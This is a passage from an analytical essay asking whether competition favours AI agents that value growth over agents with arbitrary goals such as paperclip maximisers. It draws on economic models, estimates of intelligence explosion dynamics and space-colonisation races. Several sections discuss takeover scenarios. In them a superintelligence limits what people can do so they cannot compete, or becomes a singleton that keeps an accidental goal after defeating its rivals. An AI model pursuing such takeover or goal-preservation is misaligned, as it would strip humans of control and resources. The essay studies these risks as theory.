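Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, models households and businesses in this way, using programs such as AlphaGo as his example. A household plans its spending for a limited number of periods. It judges each plan by the enjoyment it would bring during those periods, plus an estimated value for the wealth left at the end. The estimate is necessarily imperfect because it accounts for only a few features of the household's situation. Woodford notes that if the estimate were exact, the household wouldn't need to plan ahead.

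A paperclip maximiser could do the same by giving each machine left at the end of its plan a value of v batches. Building a machine would then look better than making a batch if

A × H + v > 1.

If the agent looks only one year ahead, it will build machines as long as v is more than 0.9. The correct value is usually far higher. With 50 years to go and a return of 10%, an extra machine will eventually lead to about 55 more batches, since the agent can use it to build others. Even a very rough estimate of v would therefore make the agent invest, though its terminal goal would still be to have more paperclips.

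The agent also needs some way to learn v. In Woodford's model, the household uses its present estimate to work out how good its best plan is, and then revises the estimate:

new v = old v + γ × (value under the best plan − old v),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly it learns. Woodford states that in a constant environment, the estimate settles at the value that a household with unlimited foresight would use.

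Suppose a paperclip maximiser looks one year ahead, starts with v = 0, and uses γ = 1. A machine makes 0.1 batches in a year, so the first revision raises v to 0.1. The second adds another year's production, which raises v to 0.2. Each revision effectively lets the agent look one year further ahead. After nine revisions v reaches 0.9, and the agent starts to invest once v exceeds that.

If the agent made one revision a year, it would lose about ten years of growth. A rival that had invested from the start would then have about 2.7 times as much capital, but the two would grow at the same rate from then on. If the agent could make all the revisions in advance, as chess programs do when they train by playing against themselves, it would lose no time.

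A learned value can also be wrong. Suppose the agent's estimate becomes very high during decades of growth, and it notices the deadline only a year in advance. It will keep building machines until year 99 and make 1,993 batches instead of 8,103. Because it invests too much, it keeps up with a pure growth-seeker until year 99, even though it is bad at achieving its own goal.

The opposite mistake is more useful to the efficiency argument. An agent that has learned the value of factories but has no experience of basic research might undervalue research. Woodford and Xie study a similar difficulty in a financial crisis in *Policy Options at the Zero Lower Bound When Foresight is Limited* (2019). They assume that households and businesses have learned values that suit normal conditions and can't adjust them to an unfamiliar shock or policy.

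In one of their simulations, the central bank promises to make up for low inflation during a crisis by allowing higher inflation later. Output and prices fall less if the bank has already followed this policy for a long time, because people have learned to take it into account when they value their wealth. That experience makes a considerable difference when people plan only a few quarters ahead, but very little when they plan at least five years ahead. If the same is true of AI, an agent that can plan far ahead won't depend much on having learned the right values from experience.

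An agent that wants growth for its own sake could also misjudge something new. If it wants machines, it must still learn that research leads to more of them, just as a paperclip maximiser must. A terminal desire for growth therefore helps most when the agent has poor foresight, growth is slow, and the things it wants directly happen to be the ones that produce growth. A superintelligence is unlikely to be in that position for long, though an early AI might be.

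A paperclip maximiser that has learned to value machines can look a lot like an agent whose terminal goal is growth, since both build machines without calculating what they are for. If machines stopped being useful for making paperclips, the maximiser would gradually lower its estimate of their value and stop building them, while the growth-seeker would carry on.

### Ordinary paperclip maximisers

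Jessica Taylor argues in an essay that paperclip maximisers that are not superintelligent are already common. People pursue many goals that have little to do with survival, reproduction or other human values, and doing so still leads them to develop generally useful resources and skills. Athletes who want to win at sport become fitter. Chess players and programmers have helped develop methods for finding good moves, and these methods are useful in AI. Mathematicians study number theory mostly for its own sake, and their work has produced codes such as RSA. People who want Bitcoin pay for computing equipment, although the puzzles their computers solve are nearly useless in themselves.

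Taylor develops the idea with a thought experiment from the blogger Curtis Yarvin. An invulnerable alien called Fnargl, who can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, comes to Earth to rule for a thousand years and then leave with as much gold as possible. Miners need food and tools, and they dig faster with machines, so Fnargl needs other people to make these things. He therefore gets more gold by running a normal economy with fair courts and predictable taxes, paid in gold, than by sending everyone to the mines. His subjects prosper as a result, although he doesn't care about them.

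Yarvin adds that Fnargl will have less reason to look after the economy as his departure approaches. In the AK model, if the return on investment stayed at 2% a year, Fnargl should reinvest everything for the first 950 years and devote the last 50 to collecting gold.

Taylor grants that a civilisation could do better on any given measure by aiming at it directly instead of at gold. But she thinks a simple goal helps people cooperate and make consistent choices, because they can judge every decision by the same standard. A company can compare a new factory with a new advertising campaign by asking which will bring in more profit, whereas a committee with a dozen aims may contradict itself. Simplicity favours maximising paperclips over complicated human goals, but it gives paperclips no advantage over energy or money, which are just as easy to count.

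Her examples are good evidence that people can pursue an arbitrary goal and still invest in general abilities, but weaker evidence that such a goal puts them at no disadvantage. Chess players and mathematicians also have ordinary human desires, and they depend on a larger economy that other people maintain for other reasons. Chess clubs also don't have to compete for survival with organisations whose only goal is to grow.

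Taylor doesn't expect a superintelligence to be as harmless as these examples. Fnargl needs people to run his economy, and companies need workers and customers. A superintelligence might need neither, and would have reason to limit what people can do so that they couldn't compete with it for resources. One commenter added that because agents with different values want many of the same things, the differences in their values are hard to notice until one agent becomes powerful enough to overrule the others. Someone who watched only the investments of the paperclip maximiser with a hundred-year deadline would see no sign of its real goal until year 90.

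## When does a small loss of efficiency become decisive?

A patient paperclip maximiser may put as much into growth as an agent that wants only growth and still gain slightly less, because it uses some of its effort to check plans against its goal. Suppose this makes its research 1% slower than a rival's. It might stay slightly behind for ever or fall so far behind that the rival can ignore it, depending on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder to find.

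### The idea-production equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, for example by providing better instruments, and negative if new ones are harder because the easy discoveries have already been made.

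The value of φ matters greatly to an agent with a small handicap. The worked examples below use handicaps and growth rates invented for illustration, and they are not forecasts.

### Diminishing returns

If λ is 1 and φ is −2, then each time technology doubles, an agent needs eight times as many researchers to keep improving it by the same percentage a year. In the long run, technology is therefore proportional to the cube root of research effort.

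Suppose two agents both increase their research effort by 3% a year, but one always does 10% less research than the other. Technology improves by 1% a year for both, and the handicapped agent's technology is about 3.5% below the leader's (0.9^(1/3) ≈ 0.965). This is a level loss, meaning that the agent stays three and a half years behind however long the two continue. The gap doesn't widen, because the leader has already made the easier discoveries, while the other agent still has a few of them left.

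### Steady exponential growth

If φ is 1, a research staff of constant size improves technology by the same percentage every year. With λ still at 1, an agent that does 1% less research improves its technology 1% more slowly, say by 9.9% a year instead of 10%. This growth-rate loss widens the gap without limit, but the leader needs about 690 years to have twice as much technology as its rival.

By then the leader's technology has doubled 100 times and the rival's 99 times. A twofold gap takes 100 doublings at any speed, so if technology doubled every month, the gap would open in just over eight years. But 100 doublings multiply technology by about 10^30, and some resource would probably run out first. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Growing 5,000-fold takes only about 12 doublings, after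 which an agent with a 1% handicap would have about 8% less than the leader.

### Increasing returns

Now let φ be 2 and keep research staff constant, so that technology grows in proportion to its square. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the leader starts with a growth rate of 10% a year, and a rival with the same starting technology grows 1% more slowly at any given level of technology.

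| Year | Leader's technology (start = 1) | Rival's technology | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 9 | 10 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 50 | twofold |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 91 | elevenfold |

According to the equation, the leader's technology becomes infinite in year 10, when the rival's is only 100 times its starting level. The rival's technology becomes infinite 37 days later.

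That short delay explains the result. An agent that is always 1% slower reaches each stage about 1% later than the leader, so after ten years it is about five weeks behind. Under steady growth, five weeks of progress is 1% of the total, but just before an explosion it is nearly all of it. A 37-day head start would have cancelled the handicap and kept the slower agent about 1% ahead the whole way.

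### Researchers that an agent can buy

The example of diminishing returns assumes that the supply of researchers grows at its own pace, as a human population does. AI researchers run on machines, so an agent with better technology can produce more output and use it to buy machines to run more researchers. Trammell and Korinek analyze the consequences.

Suppose first that machines do the research but people are still essential for making everything else. Research effort then rises in proportion to technology. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, this weakens diminishing returns but doesn't overcome them. Technology becomes proportional to the square root of the share of resources an agent devotes to research, so an agent that devotes a 10% smaller share has 5.1% less technology, instead of 3.5% less.

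If machines can do all the work, they can also build more machines. In that case growth becomes explosive if

λ / (1 − α) > 1 − φ,

where α is the percentage by which output rises when the number of machines rises by 1%. With the same λ and φ, α must be more than two-thirds. Trammell and Korinek suggest that full automation could raise it from about 33% to 95%, with natural resources accounting for the rest. An agent could then have an explosion even though ideas were getting harder to find as quickly as in the example of diminishing returns, because it could build researchers faster than the problems became harder. It would still need time to build the factories.

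Software might avoid that delay. If a new algorithm lets the same computer chips run twice as many AI researchers, research effort doubles without any new hardware. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research,

r = λ / (1 − φ).

The parameter r is the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is more than 1, each round of improvement supplies more new researchers than the next round needs, and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, progress gradually fades.

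### How an explosion would end

Nobody expects a real agent's technology to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of training data and of what any reasoner could work out without doing experiments. If technology in the table were capped at 1,000 times its starting level, the leader would reach that ceiling in year 9.99 and its rival would reach it 37 days later. After that the two would be equal, unless the leader had used those 37 days to stop its rival.

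The time each round of improvement takes could also end the acceleration. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

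Ord shows that this delay, which he calls the generation time, determines whether an infinite explosion is possible even in theory. If each generation of AI takes at least a month to produce the next, there are at most 12 generations in a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so the year's total is finite, however large the improvements are. An infinite explosion requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

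This seems very unlikely, since training a model takes time and building a chip factory takes longer. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while machines took over from people, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off. An agent with a 1% handicap would fall furthest behind during the acceleration. During the exponential phase it would lose one doubling in every hundred, and it could catch up once the leader reached a ceiling. Ord warns, however, that rapid self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

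### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will grow at an accelerating rate for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not the people working on them.

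His most relevant example is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that keeping chips improving at the same rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years, following Moore's law, it doubled about 21 times over the same period. Trammell and Korinek use this kind of comparison to put r at about 5 for semiconductors, assuming the industry gained nothing from outside research. If better chips could have supplied the extra researchers, they would have supplied far more than the industry needed. Thorstad has a stronger argument that chip progress is running into physical limits, since the best transistors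 are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is only about 1/3, which matches the example of diminishing returns. Some of the apparent decline in research productivity may have occurred because the average researcher probably became less able as a larger share of the population went into research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that allowing for this raises r to about 3/5. An agent that could copy its best AI researcher would avoid this decline in ability, but an r of 3/5 is still too low for research to accelerate on its own.

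Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. For example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Ord points out that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, and one could equally well call its progress exponential. The example therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI's ability to do research will grow slowly.

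As evidence on the other side, Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to find. He admits that this is a great oversimplification. The problems that are hard for evolution may also differ from those that are hard for engineers.

### Work that nobody can speed up

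The parts of research that machines can't do may also limit how much it accelerates. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth depends less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". If research needs some contribution that only humans can make, unlimited progress everywhere else may not produce an explosion. Thorstad calculates that if a process has ten equally long steps and nine become instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

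Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the American economy and conclude that "weak links" restrain growth. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their figures suggest that output will be about 4% higher by 2040, and that an explosion might become noticeable only after 2100. The post objects that their model treats AI research like any other research, so it leaves out AI that improves itself. It also suggests that AI could raise λ and φ by helping scientists choose better experiments and combine old results. These are reasonable objections to using the model as a forecast of AI progress, but they don't show that the weak links will disappear.

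Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes weak links in a model of AI research. He distinguishes efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Standard models treat many mediocre researchers as a perfect substitute for a brilliant one. In his model, extra copies of an AI can't make up for tasks that none of them can do, so a lasting acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

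An explosion in AI software doesn't require complete automation, as long as the human share of the work shrinks quickly. Tadepalli estimates the rate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every 131 days. His central estimate is that each doubling of research effort cuts the human share to about two-fifths of what it was. On these figures, weak links are unlikely to prevent an explosion, though the estimate assumes that the remaining work is hard for AI only because it takes people a long time.

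### Returns to research on AI

It is less clear whether efficiency improves fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency grows about as fast as the research effort behind it, which gives an r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both efficiency and capability improved fast enough for an explosion in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and come from a period when humans did most of the research.

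The table compares his estimate with others that he and Trammell and Korinek report. The last column illustrates how much technology an agent would lose by always doing 10% less research, if its research effort grew independently of its technology.

| Field | Estimated r | Loss from 10% less research |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 | 3.5% |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 8% |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 11% |
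| Computer vision | 1.26 | 12% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 18% |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 41% |

The figures for computer vision and language models come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort, and they stress that this is a poor measure. For example, language models benefited from ideas developed for computer vision, so counting only papers about language leaves out some of the relevant work. They also doubt that an equation made for economies growing by a few percent a year will hold when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold.

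Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what these estimates would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. They use an average λ of 1.4, which implies that two researchers working at once achieve more than twice as much as one. In most models, λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

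Chan and colleagues also point out that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some apparent software improvements may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Does AI research need more computing power?

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of extra AI researchers may have to wait to run their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of the research effort at leading companies comes from computing power and one-third from people. Under a common assumption about how the two combine, increasing only the number of researchers is about a third as effective as increasing both. Adjusting for this brings all their central estimates of r below 1.

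The result depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if companies could easily substitute it for researchers, they should have bought much more of it per employee.

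In one version of the analysis, the companies did that, and the two inputs looked like good substitutes. The other version assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models, so the relevant quantity is the number of nearly full-sized experiments a company can run. In that version, researchers and experiments looked like strict complements, meaning that more of one is useless without more of the other. An explosion would then require φ to be more than 1. But if φ were that high, a fixed team of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

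The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption practically fixes the number of full-sized experiments, so they warn that the second version could be badly wrong.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives reasons to think the bottleneck is weaker. The largest models have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer full-sized experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for each smaller experiment. According to the note, a shortage of computing power might eventually stop an explosion, but there is a 10% to 40% chance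 of a very large one, equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in computing power for training within a year.

A bottleneck would also reduce the effect of an agent's handicap. In one of Forethought's examples, without more computing power, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today, however many researchers there were. With a thousand times today's research labour, it would go 4.9 times as fast. An agent with 10% less labour than that would be only about 0.6% slower, because with either amount of labour it would spend most of its time waiting for experiments. The difference would be larger if tracking its goal used computing power that the experiments needed.

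Without a bottleneck, the handicap would matter more, but perhaps not much more. Suppose Chan and colleagues' central estimates are right and one agent's research always goes 1% more slowly than its rival's. After 17 months, when the leader's progress has become ten times as fast, its software would be about 25% better than the slower agent's, and the slower agent would reach the same point five days later. If tracking its goal slowed it by only 0.01%, it would be little more than an hour behind. Competing developers are likely to start weeks or months apart, which at these rates would matter far more than the slowdown from tracking a goal.

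## Does competition remove agents that want something other than growth?

An agent a few days behind a single rival may catch up, but even a small lasting disadvantage against many rivals could leave it with almost nothing over a very long time. The selection claim therefore depends partly on whether agents with arbitrary goals could survive such competition. Economists have studied a peaceful version of this question, in which agents compete only by saving, investing and trading.

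### The most patient household

In his 1928 article on saving, Ramsey also considered a society whose members differ in patience. He conjectured that it would divide into two classes, with thrifty people at Bliss and improvident people at subsistence level.

Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In his model, households live forever, earn wages, and can save but not borrow. Capital has diminishing returns, so the interest rate falls as households save more. Suppose one household discounts the future at 2% a year and another at 4%. Once the interest rate falls below 4%, the second household would rather spend its savings than keep them. The first keeps saving until the rate reaches 2%. In the long run, the first household owns all the capital and the second lives on its wages. Hayashi (2020) notes that this happens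 regardless of what the households earn or how much capital each starts with.

Becker also assumes that no household can influence prices, which is hard to believe when one household owns all the capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a stream of newcomers who arrive with no wealth. They find that less patient households can then sometimes keep some of the capital permanently.

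### Patience and accurate beliefs

In Becker's model, agents know the future with certainty. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study agents who are uncertain and may have mistaken beliefs. Their main result applies to complete markets, where agents can bet on or insure against every possible event. The agents live forever, and the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits. Each agent values enjoyment in the next period β times as much as the same enjoyment now, where β is the agent's discount factor and lies between 0 and 1.

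An agent "vanishes" in this model if its consumption dwindles towards zero. Blume and Easley prove that only discount factors and beliefs determine who vanishes, so a cautious agent and a daring one have the same prospects if they are equally patient and well informed. In a later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), they combine the two factors in a survival index for the case where each period's events are independent of earlier ones:

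s = ln β − I.

Here I measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the true probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An agent vanishes if any other agent has a higher index.

Suppose two agents have correct beliefs and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98. Both have logarithmic utility, so a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. Each period, such an agent spends a share of its wealth equal to one minus its discount factor, so the first spends 1% and the second 2%. The ratio of the second agent's wealth to the first's therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.98/0.99 each period and halves in about 68 periods. After about 680 periods, it is roughly a thousandth of its starting value.

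Mistaken beliefs can reduce an agent's wealth as much as impatience can. Suppose a third agent has a discount factor of 0.99 but thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. It puts 60% of its investments into an asset that pays out on heads and 40% into one that pays out on tails. At fair prices, its investments grow by 20% after heads and shrink by 20% after tails. After one head and one tail, it has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it invested, a loss of about 2% per toss. Its survival index is about −0.030, compared with −0.020 for the second agent, so the second agent will outlast it despite being less patient.

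These results depend on complete markets, in which agents can bet on or insure against everything. Blume and Easley find that when markets are incomplete, the shape of an agent's utility function can also affect whether the agent survives, and markets may not favour accurate beliefs.

### When the economy grows

Blume and Easley also warn that their conclusions may fail if the total amount of goods grows too quickly. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies a growing economy where some investors are wrong about the average growth rate. The mistaken investors can't survive in the long run if all investors have the same preferences, but when preferences differ, survival depends on relative risk aversion as well as on patience and accuracy.

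Relative risk aversion is the number θ from the saving formulas. It matters here because an agent with a high θ expects to be richer later, when an extra unit will be worth much less to it, so it spends more now. If nobody is uncertain or mistaken, the agent that survives is the one with the lowest value of

ρ + θ × g,

where ρ is time preference and g is the economy's growth rate.

Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year. One agent has a time preference of 1% and a θ of 2, which gives 1% + 2 × 3% = 7%. Another has a time preference of 3% and a θ of 1, which gives 3% + 1 × 3% = 6%. The second agent ends up with nearly everything because its figure is lower, although it is less patient. Without growth, the figures would be 1% and 3%, and the first agent would end up with nearly everything.

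Kogan, Ross and colleagues looked for the most general conditions under which markets eliminate the effects of bad forecasts. They found that markets do this if either the total amount of goods or the agents' relative risk aversion has an upper limit, but that the result can't be extended much beyond these cases.

### What the markets reward

The results of these models don't depend on what the agents use their goods for. If a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have the same patience, beliefs and attitude to risk, neither will drive out the other. Competition in these models favours patience and accurate beliefs, and in a growing economy a low θ, but it doesn't favour any particular terminal goal.

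Blume and Easley do leave out the agent that the efficiency argument expects to win, one that wants only to grow. They require every discount factor to be below 1, so every agent in their logarithmic example spends something. An agent that wanted only to grow would spend nothing, and its wealth relative to that of an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would double about every 69 periods. Early spending reduces an agent's relative wealth whatever it buys, so a paperclip maximiser that put off making paperclips would keep up with the growth-only agent while it waited.

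Blume and Easley describe a similar problem for companies, based on a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. In an uncertain world, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends, with later ones discounted, will almost certainly fail eventually, because it can't use money it has paid to its owners to get through a bad year. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever, so after a long time practically all the surviving firms will be ones that didn't maximise profits for their owners. This is good evidence that competition can remove agents that pursue a goal other than growth too eagerly. It doesn't show that a patient agent with the same goal would fail, since the firm that fails accepts a risk of ruin in return for earlier dividends.

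In all of these models, agents also lose wealth only through their own choices. The impatient household sells its capital because it prefers to consume more now, and the models don't allow anyone to take what it has left. Real competitors might fight, steal or race for things that nobody owns yet.

### Races for unclaimed territory

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) imagines such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, with colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches probes to found new colonies. Nobody can enforce claims to distant stars, so each star belongs to whoever lands there first. Hanson also assumes that colonists have varied values, colonies act independently, and the process continues for a very long time.

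He concludes that the colonists at the front will be those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 probes, of which one in 100 survives the journey, so it founds ten new colonies. With the same resources, a rival could launch 100 faster probes with the same survival rate, and found only one colony, but sooner. If its descendants do the same, they will gradually pull ahead and reach every new star first. Speeds at the front stop rising only when nobody can go faster without dying out, at which point each colony there leaves one successor on average. By then, colonists at the front are using for speed everything they could have used to multiply or make paperclips.

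Selection in Hanson's model is much harsher than selection in the market. An agent can't stay at the front if it pursues a further goal or thinks more deeply than the journey requires. The model favours speed, so it gives little support to Land's claim that competition favours intelligence for its own sake.

Hanson's model requires many generations, because the fastest colonists need time to pull ahead. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short journeys with a plan to send probes over very long distances. That plan involves few generations, so there is less opportunity for competition to change what the colonists do.

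The number of generations also affects how often goals change by accident. Suppose each new colony has a 0.1% chance of having a different goal from its parent. About 63% of family lines will have changed at least once after 1,000 generations, compared with 0.2% after two. Selection can favour a pure growth-seeker only if one exists, and a process with few generations and accurate copying might never produce one by accident.

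### The cost of carrying another goal

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman replies to Hanson that an agent with a goal beyond expansion could win almost as much of the universe as one that only wants to expand. He imagines a race between two civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people living rich, happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. He argues that the Eudaimonians can behave almost exactly like the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives.

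In the meantime, the Eudaimonians' probes have to carry instructions about what to do in the end. Shulman suggests that these might add only a billionth to the enormous amount of data a probe would already need for navigation and manufacturing. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the extra instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts. At close to the speed of light, setting off four days earlier would make up for this.

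This handicap of one trillionth is too small to matter because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. Shulman puts the limit at a small number of billions of light-years. If space held endless unclaimed resources, the handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

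Both civilisations would probably waste a great deal along the way. They might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with only a minute chance of reaching the front. The Eudaimonians would do this only as long as it increased the resources they had in the end. They would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached, which could be a large share of the total. About 27% of a sphere's volume lies in the outermost tenth of its radius, so an agent that burned everything until it was nine-tenths of the way out and then stopped burning could still keep about a quarter of its territory, provided rivals didn't get ahead of it during the last stretch.

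Hanson accepted much of this in a comment on Shulman's post, agreeing that a civilisation controlling a large part of the front at the start could control a large part of the unburned resources at the end. It would first have to compete as hard as everyone else, and wait to use its territory until it had fallen too far behind the front to make a difference there. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

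Shulman's figures are guesses, and his argument would still work if the fraction were not exactly a trillionth, as long as the extra goal uses no resources except storage until the race is over. That is plausible for a paperclip maximiser, which doesn't care how its probes behave along the way, but less plausible for the Eudaimonians if the fastest probes would have to suffer. One commenter worried about this and about the resources needed to defend territory afterwards. Shulman thought that probes would have little room for computation, since they would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding. He also thought that a civilisation under threat could use up its resources quickly instead of guarding them for trillions of years.

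### When copying a rival isn't enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to these questions in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He calls Shulman's kind of reply the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, an agent with good values has no built-in disadvantage, because it can copy whatever its rivals do to gain power. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser can behave identically until they decide how to use the power they have gained.

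Carlsmith thinks this may well be false, and he separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is that both sides in an arms race may waste resources although both would prefer to stop. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could solve this with an enforceable agreement. The second is that a pure locust wants to burn resources, so it has no reason to agree. If burning a galaxy made its probes 1% faster, it would gladly do so every time, whereas a paperclip maximiser would lose the galaxy it wanted to turn into paperclips.

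How much this matters depends on how easily an agent can defend what it holds. If defence is easy, a paperclip maximiser can stop racing once it has claimed its share, and the locusts can only move on. One commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Attackers would have to send their forces a very long way, while defenders could draw on a whole star system. But the commenter also noted that the most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge an attack, and that locusts might benefit from setting off destructive chain reactions such as supernovas. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about space warfare, which seems sensible.

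He lists several other ways copying a rival might fail. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, or may need to protect fragile humans. Its rival may save effort by not caring whether its descendants share its values. The rival may also act sooner because it doesn't stop to ask whether its methods are wrong. A race to launch probes would make haste especially useful. A paperclip maximiser would face few of these problems, though it would still need to keep its descendants loyal. An advantage for hasty agents would also count against the view that competition rewards reflection.

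Carlsmith concedes that he is "allowed to pick the value system" that good values have to compete with. For almost any agent, someone can imagine a rival slightly better suited to the contest, but such a rival won't necessarily appear. If the only powerful agents are a paperclip maximiser, a staple maximiser and a few humane AIs, competition may not produce a locust.

But an agent can gain an advantage without caring only about growth. Carlsmith sees a constant pressure towards valuing useful things for their own sake, since each small step in that direction may help an agent compete. Agents might also rewrite their own goals under pressure from rivals, as Miller and colleagues expect in a crowded world. How much competition would change agents' goals depends on how much those goals vary and how large the advantage is. If wanting growth for its own sake makes an agent only a trillionth faster,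 random events would outweigh the advantage.

### An agent without rivals

Competition can't remove an agent that has already defeated its competitors. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom calls such an agent a singleton and discusses it as a way to keep evolution from destroying what people value. He imagines an economy of uploads, human minds running on computers. The uploads might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until nobody conscious was left. Or the most productive uploads might copy themselves until they had crowded out those that spent time on friendship, art or play. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could reliably prevent such outcomes over the long term. A singleton could be a democratic world government rather than a tyrant.

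In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) likewise argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but there is little cooperation on a larger scale.

A singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with no serious rivals, could preserve the goal of making paperclips as easily as it could preserve friendship. A paperclip maximiser that gained a decisive early lead could therefore keep its goal even if it would have lost a longer contest. Explosive growth would make such a lead more likely.

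*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a singleton, an agent that has taken over the world, would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants, watch for new dangers and prepare for threats it can't fully predict. The essay adds that such an agent would have to be thoughtful enough to conquer the world and yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training.

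Agents do need intelligence, but this doesn't support the essay's argument much. A paperclip maximiser that needs a highly intelligent security service to protect its factories has good reason to run one. It could spend 99% of its resources on security and still make paperclips with the remaining 1%, since no rival would be there to exploit the resources diverted from security. It could also recognise that its goal was an accident without seeing this as a reason to give it up.

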